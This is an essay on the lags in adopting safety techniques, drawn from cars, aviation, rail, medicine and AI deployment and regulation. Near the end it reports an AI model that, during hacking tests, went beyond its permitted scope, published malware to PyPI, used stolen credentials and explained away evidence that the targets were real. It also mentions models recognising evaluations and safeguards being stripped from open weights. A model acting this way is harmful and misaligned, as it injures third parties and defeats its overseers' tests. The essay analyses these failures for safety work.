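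If they always scrap the oldest, every scrapped car lacks the feature until none are left. Coverage rises by one fifteenth of the fleet each year and reaches 95% after 0.95 × 15, or about 14 years. If they scrap cars at random, some of the cars they scrap already have the feature. The share without it after t years is then (14/15)^t, which falls to 5% when

t = ln(20) / ln(15/14) ≈ 43 years

The table adds a slower rate of replacement, one twentieth a year:

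| Share replaced each year | Cars scrapped | Years to 50% | Years to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifteenth | Oldest first | 7.5 | 14 |
| One fifteenth | At random | 10 | 43 |
| One twentieth | Oldest first | 10 | 19 |
| One twentieth | At random | 13.5 | 58 |

Depending on which cars are scrapped, the time to reach 50% of the fleet varies by only a few years, but the time to reach 95% varies by a factor of three. A forecaster who slightly misjudges how long people keep old cars can therefore get the 50% date right and still miss the 95% date by years.

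In practice, owners fall between the two extremes of scrapping the oldest cars first and scrapping cars at random. They scrap few new cars, apart from those wrecked in crashes, but some cars stay in use for decades. In 2012 HLDI estimated that if every new car from model year 2013 had forward collision warning, which alerts drivers to an obstacle ahead, the feature would reach 95% of registered vehicles in 2034. That is 21 years, much closer to the time it would take under oldest-first scrapping than under random scrapping.

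One twentieth of the fleet per year is probably the better estimate of the current American replacement rate. Actuarial Review's *The Shifting Vehicle Fleet* reports a 2025 talk in which HLDI's Kay Wakeman said that about 15 million new vehicles a year join almost 300 million already on the road. The fleet's average age is a rough check on this estimate. At that rate, the average car would be about 10 years old if owners scrapped the oldest cars first and about 20 if they scrapped cars at random. The actual average is within that range, at 12.8 years according to the National Safety Council.

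Simple division can also overstate the delay. *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012), a Cars.com article, divided 240 million registered vehicles by 10 million new ones a year and concluded that a feature would need at least 24 years to reach the whole fleet. By that reasoning, reaching 95% of the fleet would take at least 23 years, compared with HLDI's estimate of 21. The 10 million figure is too low, probably because it counts only vehicles registered during their own model year. Owners had registered 10.8 million vehicles from model year 2008 by the 2008 count, but 13.6 million by the 2010 count.

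### Why the forecast for ESC slipped

In 2012 the Highway Loss Data Institute expected electronic stability control to reach 95% of registered vehicles in 2029. Its forecast was 2032 in the 2015 bulletin, 2033 in the 2020 bulletin, 2035 in the 2022 and 2023 bulletins, and 2034 in the 2024 bulletin.

| Bulletin | Assumed yearly growth in new registrations | Year ESC reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | None | 2029 |
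| 2015 | 2.0% | 2032 |
| 2020 | 1.2% | 2033 |
| 2022 | 0.5% | 2035 |
| 2023 | 0.2% | 2035 |
| 2024 | 0.7% | 2034 |

Slow sales of new cars do not explain the first slip in the 95% date, from 2029 to 2032. Automotive Fleet reported that in 2012 HLDI expected half of registered vehicles to have ESC about 20 years after its introduction. That forecast was roughly right. HLDI also raised its sales forecast in 2015, which on its own would have made the 95% date earlier.

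The likelier cause is that owners were keeping old cars for longer than HLDI had assumed. The 2012 forecast used average scrappage rates from records going back to 1976, and those records included many cars that wore out sooner than modern ones do. By 2015 HLDI had noticed that scrappage rates had been falling by about 0.2% a year for 30 years, and it assumed they would keep falling. The average age of American passenger vehicles has risen another 10.3% in the past ten years.

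There is some evidence against this explanation. When HLDI tried several slower scrappage rates in 2015, its forecasts for the next 20 years changed little. But it tested them on front crash prevention, rear cameras and adaptive headlights, which many new cars still lacked, so those forecasts depended more on what carmakers would do. Some of the slip may also come from corrections to the registration data, which HLDI began using after 2012.

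From 2015 onwards, the faster HLDI expected sales to grow, the earlier it expected ESC to reach 95%. New registrations fell by 22% in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and when fewer new cars are sold, old ones tend to stay on the road longer. In December 2020, HLDI calculated that a slump like the one of 2007–09 would delay the 95% date from 2033 to 2035.

High prices for new cars may also slow the replacement of the fleet. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) quotes critics, including some members of Congress, who blame safety technology for making new cars more expensive. David Harkey, who leads HLDI's parent organisation, instead blames convenience features such as powered tailgates and better sound systems, but agrees that high prices could lead Americans to keep older, less safe vehicles. If the critics are even partly right, requiring an expensive safety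 feature on new cars would delay the spread of every safety feature those cars already have.

Safer cars may also slow turnover by surviving longer. HLDI has found that vehicles with ESC stay on the road longer than those without it, which raises ESC's share of the fleet but delays the spread of later technologies. HLDI leaves this longer survival out of its forecasts because small changes in scrappage had little effect on the results.

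The forecast date of 2034 could easily slip again. Between 2019 and 2023, the share of registered vehicles without ESC fell from 31% to 20%, or by about a tenth of its value each year. At that pace, it would reach 5% in about 2036. To meet the forecast, owners would have to scrap the remaining vehicles somewhat faster, which is plausible because those vehicles are getting older.

Newer features also take years to spread through the fleet. Rear cameras have been mandatory in new vehicles since May 2018, but HLDI's 2025 update, as summarised by the National Safety Council, predicts that 22% of registered vehicles will still lack one in 2029.

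### How slow turnover hides the benefit

When most vehicles still lack a safety feature, national statistics may barely show its benefit. In *The Effect of ESC on Passenger Vehicle Rollover Fatality Trends*, Sivinski (2014) found no significant fall in rollover deaths relative to other road deaths, although ESC is very effective at preventing rollovers. Sivinski found a clear decline only after limiting the analysis to newer vehicles and the kinds of rollover that ESC can prevent. Someone looking only at the national totals three years after the ESC rule took full effect could have concluded that the rule had failed.

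Slow turnover does not explain every disappointing result, however. In 2006 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimated that ESC could prevent 10,000 fatal crashes a year if all new vehicles had it, but that could happen only after those vehicles had replaced nearly all the old ones. IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* estimates that ESC saved 682 lives in 2010. Webb (2017), in *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015*, estimates that it saved more than 7,000 over the next five years, or about 1,400 a year.

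About 27% of registered vehicles had ESC available in 2010, and around 40% on average over the following five years. Scaling the lives saved up to the whole fleet gives roughly 2,500 to 3,500 a year, still far below 10,000, so most of the shortfall must have other causes, such as an overoptimistic early estimate or a general fall in fatal crashes. By the same rough calculation, ESC would have prevented 500 to 700 more deaths in 2023 if the fifth of vehicles without it had been equipped.

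### AI models on servers and AI models people can download

Turnover can be almost instant for an AI model that runs on its developer's servers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way, so their developers can change the model for everyone at once. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it, and users did not have to install or buy anything.

Developers can also update the safety features of a model already in use, which is rarely practical with a car. Screening classifiers, such as Anthropic's, run separately from the main model, so a developer can use a better one with a model it trained a year ago. A technique that changes how the model itself is trained takes longer, because the developer has to train the model further or wait for the next one.

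Old versions of a model can stay in use even when the model runs on servers. Businesses that build products on a model often want a fixed version, because a change might break those products, and developers commonly keep old versions running for months. Some users also become attached to a particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users complained, and within days it restored the model for paying customers. The developer still decides when to switch an old version off, while a carmaker cannot take back a car it sold in 2005.

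Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, give up control over the copies people download. For example, anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models and run them on their own computers. If researchers discover a better safety technique, Meta can publish an improved version, but it cannot change or delete the copies people already have. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards.

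Downloaded weights may stay in circulation even longer than cars do, because files don't wear out. Old weights also become easier to use as computers get cheaper. Most people will presumably move to newer models anyway, because those are more capable, and this should gradually reduce accidents among ordinary users.

Replacing most of the copies of a model in use does much less to prevent deliberate misuse than to prevent accidents. If 95% of cars have ESC, most of the crashes it could prevent are prevented, because drivers don't seek out cars without it. But people who want to misuse AI seek out the least protected model, as Gleave argues, so replacing 95% of the copies in use would barely hinder them. For this kind of harm, a safety technique has to be ready before a developer releases the weights.

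## What shortens adoption: rules, disasters, ratings and preparation

Governments, insurers and hospitals have all found ways to bring safety techniques into use sooner. Most of these shorten the uptake lag by making adoption compulsory or profitable, or by making refusal embarrassing. They help much less when a technique is still immature, and it is often hard to tell how much they sped up adoption.

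### Rules that follow disasters

A disaster makes a preventable harm visible, so a rule officials have considered for years can suddenly pass with little opposition. This happened in American aviation in 1974 and on American railways in 2008, but the airlines complied within about 18 months, while the railways took 12 years.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early in poor visibility and hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. According to AOPA's *Enhanced ground proximity warning systems come of age*, the aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system. These systems sound an alarm when a crew is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. They compare the aircraft's height with its rate of descent, its projected path, and the position of its landing gear and flaps. Engineers had developed them only in the late 1960s.

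Seventeen days after Flight 514 crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule requiring a ground proximity warning system on all large turbine-powered airliners by 1 December 1975. The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* shows that the agency had already proposed the rule on 12 September, 80 days before the crash. The crash may still have brought the deadline forward, because the final rule gave airlines less time than the proposal had. To explain the shorter deadline, the FAA cited recent accidents in general and evidence that manufacturers could deliver in time.

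The schedule was tight, and the FAA did not adopt a detailed technical standard until May 1975. Airlines that had voluntarily installed early versions then had to modify or replace them. By October, the airlines' trade association expected only 78.5% of its members' aircraft to have the required equipment on time, and blamed slow certification and late deliveries. The FAA granted extensions to individual airlines, but none beyond 1 June 1976.

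Positive train control (PTC) took 50 years to be adopted. It automatically slows or stops a train if the driver goes too fast, ignores a signal or enters a section of track where people are working. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, first urged regulators to study automatic train control in 1970, after a collision in Connecticut. Of the accidents the NTSB investigated between 1969 and 2019, PTC could have prevented 154 (NTSB, 2021). Regulators hesitated because of the expense, and as late as 2004 the Federal Railroad Administration told Congress that the costs outweighed the direct safety benefits.

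On 12 September 2008, a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, missed a red signal, apparently while texting, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Thirty-four days later, the United States enacted a law requiring positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015. Here too, the proposal was older than the crash. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* traces it to a 2007 bill, which followed a rail accident that released chlorine gas and killed nine people.

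Most railways could not meet the deadline, so Congress extended it to 2018, with up to two more years for those that had installed the hardware. In mid-2018, PTC was running on 66% of the required freight route miles but only 2% of the required passenger route miles. Passengers had recently died in two accidents on lines where installation was unfinished. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required miles.

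The difference is mainly due to how much each technique required. An airline could fit a warning system to a single aircraft that already had a suitable altimeter, and that aircraft was safer from its next flight. PTC has to link locomotives, trackside signals, radio and dispatching software. American trains also run constantly on other companies' track, so each railway's equipment had to work with the others'. Much of this did not exist in 2008. The law ended most of the uptake lag in a month, but the railways still had to find radio frequencies, write the software and test the whole system.

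PTC was also poor value. In 2009 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that it would cost over $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, for safety benefits of $90 million a year. The adoption inequality implies that railways would have had no financial reason to install it even if they had borne all the harm from accidents. About 95% of deaths on American railways involved trespassers or level crossings, which PTC does not address. A more advanced version could have saved fuel and let more trains use the same track, but the railways chose the basic one, partly because of the deadline. The public remembers dramatic accidents better than common ones, so a disaster can speed up the adoption of an expensive technique while cheaper ways to save lives are delayed.

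### Pledges and ratings

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver does not. It first appeared on American cars in model year 2006. By model year 2015, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute, it was standard on 6% of models and optional on another 33%.

In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to make AEB standard on nearly all lighter vehicles by September 2022 and on heavier ones by September 2025. By model year 2023 it was standard on 78% of models, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 companies have now met the last target. (The pledge required AEB on 95% of vehicles made, and popular models count for more in that figure.)

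A joint pledge can work faster than a rule because it skips the legal procedure. Each company can also expect its competitors to bear the same cost. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimated that the automakers' pledge would make automatic emergency braking standard three years sooner than a rule could, according to IIHS (2016).

Safety advocates who had petitioned for a rule complained that nobody could enforce the pledge (Lowy, 2016, *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022*). Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, said the long lead time was meant to save the companies money. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety predicted that the pledge would save few lives, if any, because its standard was so low. A system passed if it cut a car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

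The table compares AEB with features the pledge did not cover, which is one way to judge the pledge. It uses the Highway Loss Data Institute's figures and assumes that adoption of each feature follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

| Feature | In the pledge? | Standard on new models | Implied speed r, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Yes | 6% (2015) to 78% (2023) | 0.50 |
| Lane departure warning | No | 2% (2014) to 65% (2023) | 0.50 |
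| AEB that detects pedestrians | No | 3% (2016) to 77% (2023) | 0.67 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | No | 2% (2017) to 23% (2023) | 0.45 |

Lane departure warning spread as fast as AEB without any pledge, and pedestrian detection spread faster. This suggests that AEB would have become common fairly soon anyway. But these features can share cameras and software. A carmaker that fits a camera to keep its promise on AEB can add a lane warning cheaply, so the pledge may have sped up all of them. Curve-adaptive headlights, which swivel as the car turns, benefited much less from shared parts. In *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019), IIHS expected them to gain only one percentage point of registered vehicles a year, though they may simply have appealed to fewer buyers.

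Safety ratings give carmakers a commercial reason to adopt a technique, because buyers can easily compare them. The share of vehicles rated "good" rose by about 2 percentage points a year in the first IIHS crash test, introduced in 1995, and by 6 points a year in a test introduced in 2012. Matt Moore of the Highway Loss Data Institute attributes the faster improvement to the growing use of ratings in marketing. Engineers also had better design software by 2012, so ratings may not be the only cause. The rapid spread of pedestrian detection, which IIHS began rating in 2019, fits Moore's explanation.

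Carmakers can also lobby to postpone a rating. NHTSA planned to add pedestrian braking, blind-spot warning and other features to its five-star programme for model year 2026. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that NHTSA delayed the change by a year after a trade group complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian test procedures.

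The federal rule on AEB has moved much more slowly than the pledge. Congress ordered minimum standards in November 2021, and NHTSA issued them in May 2024, giving carmakers until September 2029 to comply. Cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in the dark (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA expected this to save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule.

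On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says the technology has not progressed as much as expected and 2025 models had trouble in tests at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary.

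If NHTSA adopts the new date, the rule will take full effect nine years after the pledge's main deadline. That gap makes regulation look slower than it is, because the rule demands far more than the pledge did. Carmakers could meet the pledge with systems they already sold, but they cannot yet reliably meet the rule, so part of the wait is maturation lag. The deadline still gives them a reason to improve their systems, and postponing it would weaken that reason.

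### Preparing before the result arrives

British hospitals adopted dexamethasone for COVID-19 without any of this pressure. Doctors had prescribed the cheap steroid for other conditions for decades. In March 2020, researchers set up RECOVERY, a trial of several possible COVID-19 treatments. The University of Oxford's *Dexamethasone reduces death in hospitalised patients with severe respiratory complications of COVID-19* reports that the trial enrolled over 11,500 patients in more than 175 hospitals. An existing national research network supported the trial, according to *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap*.

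The organisers closed the dexamethasone part of the trial on 8 June, with 2,104 patients on the drug and 4,321 receiving usual care. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving only oxygen. Patients who needed neither did not benefit.

The government made dexamethasone part of standard treatment that afternoon. It had been stockpiling the drug since March and had 200,000 courses ready, according to Medical Xpress' *UK coronavirus patients to get dexamethasone steroid immediately* (2020). The BMJ reported that every hospital in the health service would receive instructions within 24 hours.

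There was almost no maturation lag, because doctors already knew how to use the drug, and no turnover lag, because hospitals had no old equipment to replace. The evidence lag was about three months. Unlike the small early trials of streptokinase, RECOVERY was large enough to give a clear answer the first time. A change in official treatment shows only what officials told doctors to do, so the full lag to routine use was probably longer, perhaps by days or weeks.

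Comparing Britain with other places helps to separate the causes. *The Penn Medicine COVID-19 Therapeutics Committee* describes an American hospital group that first advised against routine steroids, because they had seemed harmful in influenza, then reversed its advice after RECOVERY and changed its practice in July. The World Health Organization published its guideline on 3 September, 11 weeks after the British one, according to *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*. The trial therefore shortened the evidence lag in every country, and Britain's other preparations probably saved it a few more weeks. The stockpile may have mattered least, since the drug was easy to obtain.

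The pandemic also helped, because the trial had thousands of patients within weeks and could count deaths after only 28 days. Researchers testing a technique for preventing rare accidents have far fewer events to count, however well they prepare.

### Do rules cause adoption or follow it?

By the time a regulator requires a technique, much of the industry may already use it. Most new American car models offered electronic stability control well before it became compulsory. Enhanced ground-proximity warning, a later system that checks the aircraft's position against a map of the terrain, has a similar history. Lopez reported in FlightGlobal that American, Delta, United and Alaska had adopted it before the FAA formally proposed to require it. The airlines' trade association had also agreed to install it, at an average price of $92,500 per aircraft.

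Comparing adoption before and after a rule therefore proves little. Companies often act when they see a rule coming, so even early adoption may be due to the rule. Lopez describes the airlines' agreement as a response to the FAA's expected move. An analyst should look for a change when the regulator announces its intentions, as well as when the rule takes effect.

A rule may change the adoption curve by bringing the midpoint forward, increasing the speed or raising the ceiling. With r at 0.5, as for AEB, adoption takes only 3.3 years to go from 95% to 99% without any rule, so a rule introduced at 95% can save at most a few years for most of the remaining companies. If the last 5% would never have adopted the technique, though, only the rule will get them to do so.

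The best evidence that a rule sped up adoption comes from comparisons with a similar technique that no rule covers, or with a country that has no such rule. Evidence can also come from the companies that were slowest to adopt. If they comply just before the deadline while similar companies not covered by the rule still don't use the technique, the rule probably caused the change.

### What could speed up adoption in AI

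The European Union has the broadest rules for frontier developers. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this raises the minimum standard for all of these companies together. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

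The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, with enforcement starting in August 2026. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. A safety technique that lowered the chance of that fine by one percentage point would save the developer $15 million on average, enough to justify the $5 million technique in the earlier example.

The code mostly requires developers to assess risks and choose suitable safeguards, and seldom prescribes a particular technique. It is therefore more likely to spread methods that some developers already use than to speed up the adoption of new ones. Its effect will be hard to measure at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had all published safety frameworks before the code existed, and easier to measure at companies without a serious framework of their own.

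In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. California's penalties stop at $1 million per violation, which is too little to justify spending $5 million on a technique. Publishing the frameworks may matter more than the penalties, because it lets customers, investors and courts compare companies, much as crash ratings let buyers compare cars. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

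Liability makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks later. The timing suggests the lawsuit and publicity sped up the release, though OpenAI may already have been working on the controls. Liability works best when a court can trace a victim's harm to one product, and it does much less to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company anyway.

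Incident reports show developers which harms to prevent, but they don't always lead to prompt action. The NTSB investigated preventable train accidents for decades while railways put off an expensive remedy. It had more success with a cheap addition to ground-proximity warning systems. In February 1975, it pointed out that more than half of major airline accidents in the previous five years had happened on the approach to landing, and asked for an alarm for aircraft that descended too low (NTSB, 1975). By October, the airlines' trade association was proposing to install that alarm together with the rest of the system. Reports of AI incidents will probably also lead quickly to small fixes and slowly to costly ones. They need enough detail for other developers to act on, but California plans to publish only anonymised summaries, once a year.

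A serious AI accident could also speed up adoption, but mainly of techniques that were ready when it happened. Developers and regulators can prepare by testing safeguards early, drafting technical standards and arranging in advance who will evaluate new ones. A trial like RECOVERY would suit safeguards against frequent problems, such as attempts to extract dangerous information, because testers can count failures within days. It would be a poor fit for techniques against rare problems, such as a model occasionally deceiving its developers.

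### Agreements between developers, and antitrust law

AI developers could jointly promise to adopt a costly safeguard, as the carmakers did, so that none would lose customers by adopting it first. Felstead lists several more modest ways to cooperate, including testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and exchanging alignment methods. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 but has revealed little about how it works.

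Antitrust law may discourage such cooperation. It restricts agreements in which competitors fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter developers even from cooperation that courts would allow. American regulators published guidelines on lawful collaboration in 2000 but withdrew them in 2024. That year Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. Most of the public evidence that antitrust law is an obstacle comes from the companies, which have a commercial interest in looser rules.

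Felstead considers new legislation and guidance from regulators as remedies. Guidance may be enough for the simpler kinds of cooperation. Unlike sharing the design of a safety test, an agreement to slow development resembles a limit on output, which is among the riskiest things competitors can agree on. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. An antitrust exemption written too broadly could protect a similar agreement to adopt a safety technique late.

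The AEB pledge is a more promising model. A regulator helped broker it publicly, each carmaker filed its own commitment, and the agreement set a minimum standard without limiting how many cars anyone could sell. A regulator's involvement does not make an agreement legal, so AI developers would still benefit from written guidance. Many techniques need no agreement, because one company can publish a method and the others can copy it. An agreement matters most for a safeguard so costly that no developer will adopt it alone. If the safeguard also delays new models, competitors will struggle to agree on it without appearing to restrict output.

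## Adopted in name, in effect, and for how long

A rule or a pledge can get an organisation to say it uses a safety technique, but getting its staff to use the technique properly is harder. Many adoption figures do not distinguish claimed use from proper use. Adoption is effective when staff use the technique fully and correctly enough to produce the benefit shown in the research. This usually happens later than the announcement, and sometimes it does not happen at all.

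### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before giving the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks that this is the right patient, that the patient received antibiotics within the past hour, and that no sponge is missing. Its members also introduce themselves by name.

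Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Besides the form, each of these hospitals had a local project leader, management support, and a report on its own weak points. The researchers trained staff and visited every site. Even so, only 56.7% of patients received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, up from 34.2% before.

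Health authorities adopted the checklist quickly. The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had national programmes by the time the study appeared, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Later, almost 6,000 hospitals were "actively using" the checklist or had "expressed interest in using" it, but this count is a poor measure of how many patients it protected.

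Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used surgical safety checklists. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared surgery in the three months before each hospital introduced a checklist with surgery in the three months after.

| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
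| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Use after introduction | All six tracked steps for 56.7% of patients | At least 98% of operations from July 2010, by hospitals' own count |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so a modest benefit is still possible, but clearly nothing like the halving of deaths in the first study. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounts to about 64 lives saved over the 106,370 later operations.

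### Why Ontario saw so little benefit

One explanation is that hospitals ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The Ontario hospitals reported their own figures, knowing that the government would publish them. The patient safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted that real use was as high as reported, in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory.

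Three earlier before-and-after studies, taken together, found that checklists cut deaths by 43%. Suppose they do, but only when the team completes them. By a rough calculation, if Ontario's teams had completed the checklist in 39% of operations, deaths would have fallen by about 17%, which is just within the confidence interval. If they had completed it in 98%, deaths would have fallen by about 42%, which is far outside it. So either Ontario's hospitals overstated their use of the checklist, or it works less well than the earlier studies suggested.

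At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell only for patients whose checklist was complete, which seems to favour the first possibility. But they fell by 77%, more than a checklist seems likely to achieve. Staff are probably more likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is also more likely to die, and Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the difference.

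Training may also have been inadequate. Most of the other studies with large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or a broader set of checklists, while Ontario required no formal team training. Still, 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some educational programme or special effort, so a complete lack of preparation cannot be the reason.

The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit, because people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). At one of the eight hospitals, staff carried out all six tracked steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist arrived, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team introductions and briefings may have helped, but nobody could measure how well staff did them, and extra care because of the study could have produced the same result. But Haynes and colleagues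 found that complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

Publication bias could also make checklists look better than they are. When thousands of hospitals adopt one, some will improve by chance, and those are the most likely to publish their results. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting checklists, and three had significantly more.

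Ontario also had less room to improve. In the four hospitals from richer countries in the first study, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they compared periods longer than three months, so a lack of time to form new habits probably doesn't explain their findings.

Most likely, the checklist helps, but less than the first study suggested, and Ontario's hospitals used it less thoroughly than they reported. Nobody had tested it in a randomised trial by 2014, so some of the disappointment may have come from adopting it too early.

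The first study appeared in January 2009. Britain had a national programme within weeks, and Ontario's hospitals reported near-universal use about 18 months after the study. Ontario had still not shown effective adoption when Urbach and colleagues measured it.

### Available and fitted

Car safety figures have a similar gap, but it is easier to measure. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, automatic emergency braking was available on 36.3% of registered American vehicles in 2023. It was standard on 20.6% and an extra-cost option on the other 15.7%. The institute estimates that about 28% of vehicles actually had it, which implies that slightly under half of the buyers with a choice took it.

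| Feature, 2023 | Available | Fitted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 36% | 28% |
| Lane departure warning | 41% | 28% |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | 12% | 5% |

HLDI has to estimate the second column because it has records of each car's options from only 13 manufacturers. It expects the fitted share for automatic braking to reach 51% in 2028, a rise of about 4.6 percentage points a year. At that pace, the fitted share would reach 36% nearly two years after the available share did, so using availability as the end event would understate the lag by that much.

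Even the share of cars fitted with a safety feature can overstate protection. Drivers can turn off lane departure warning in many cars, and some do because they find the alerts annoying.

### An AI audit that missed the problem

Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits its alignment by watching how it behaves in a wide range of test situations. In a 2026 assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic wrote that this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

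All four incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. The model had to break into a fictional target, and its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository most programmers use to install Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

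The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic then reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Through its audits, Anthropic had already found and published milder examples of both underlying faults, recklessness and a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. But it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The lower rate is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating,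 correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

The incidents also show that a safeguard can be in routine use and still be missing where the harm occurs. Anthropic's released models come with classifiers that block hacking, so a count of released products alone would have shown complete adoption. The classifiers on one of these models, Claude Fable 5, would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. But developers normally leave such classifiers off when they test hacking ability, because otherwise they could not see what the model can do.

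Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it found the fourth incident only after its first search missed some of the relevant records. It has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate.

Testing can also become less thorough while keeping the same name. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers said in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks to examine a new model. Either way, the developer can truthfully announce that outsiders tested the model, much as an Ontario hospital could report a completed checklist. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are also learning to recognise when they are being evaluated, so even a long test may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

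### Training that works only where developers tried it

Safety training raises a similar difficulty, because a developer can apply it to every model and still get good behaviour only in situations that resemble the training. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". In the experience of Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

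There is also contrary evidence. In work at Anthropic by Kutasov and colleagues, for example, training carried over to very different situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

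These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers could already measure with public benchmarks, and the fixes carried over to other tests of the same fault. The PyPI incident arose in a kind of situation that nobody at Anthropic had thought to test. A developer can be fairly confident about faults it knows how to measure, but much less so about how its training will work in situations it has not imagined.

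Effective adoption is harder to establish for alignment training than for a surgical checklist. An inspector could, in principle, stand in every operating room in Ontario and count the steps completed, but nobody can list all the situations that a widely used AI model will encounter.

### Shelf life

A technique can also reach effective adoption and then stop working. Its shelf life is the time before the systems it protects change so much that it no longer works. Electronic stability control has a long shelf life, because cars skid on ice today much as they did in 1995. AI safety techniques may have much shorter shelf lives, because developers replace their models every few months with ones that have new capabilities.

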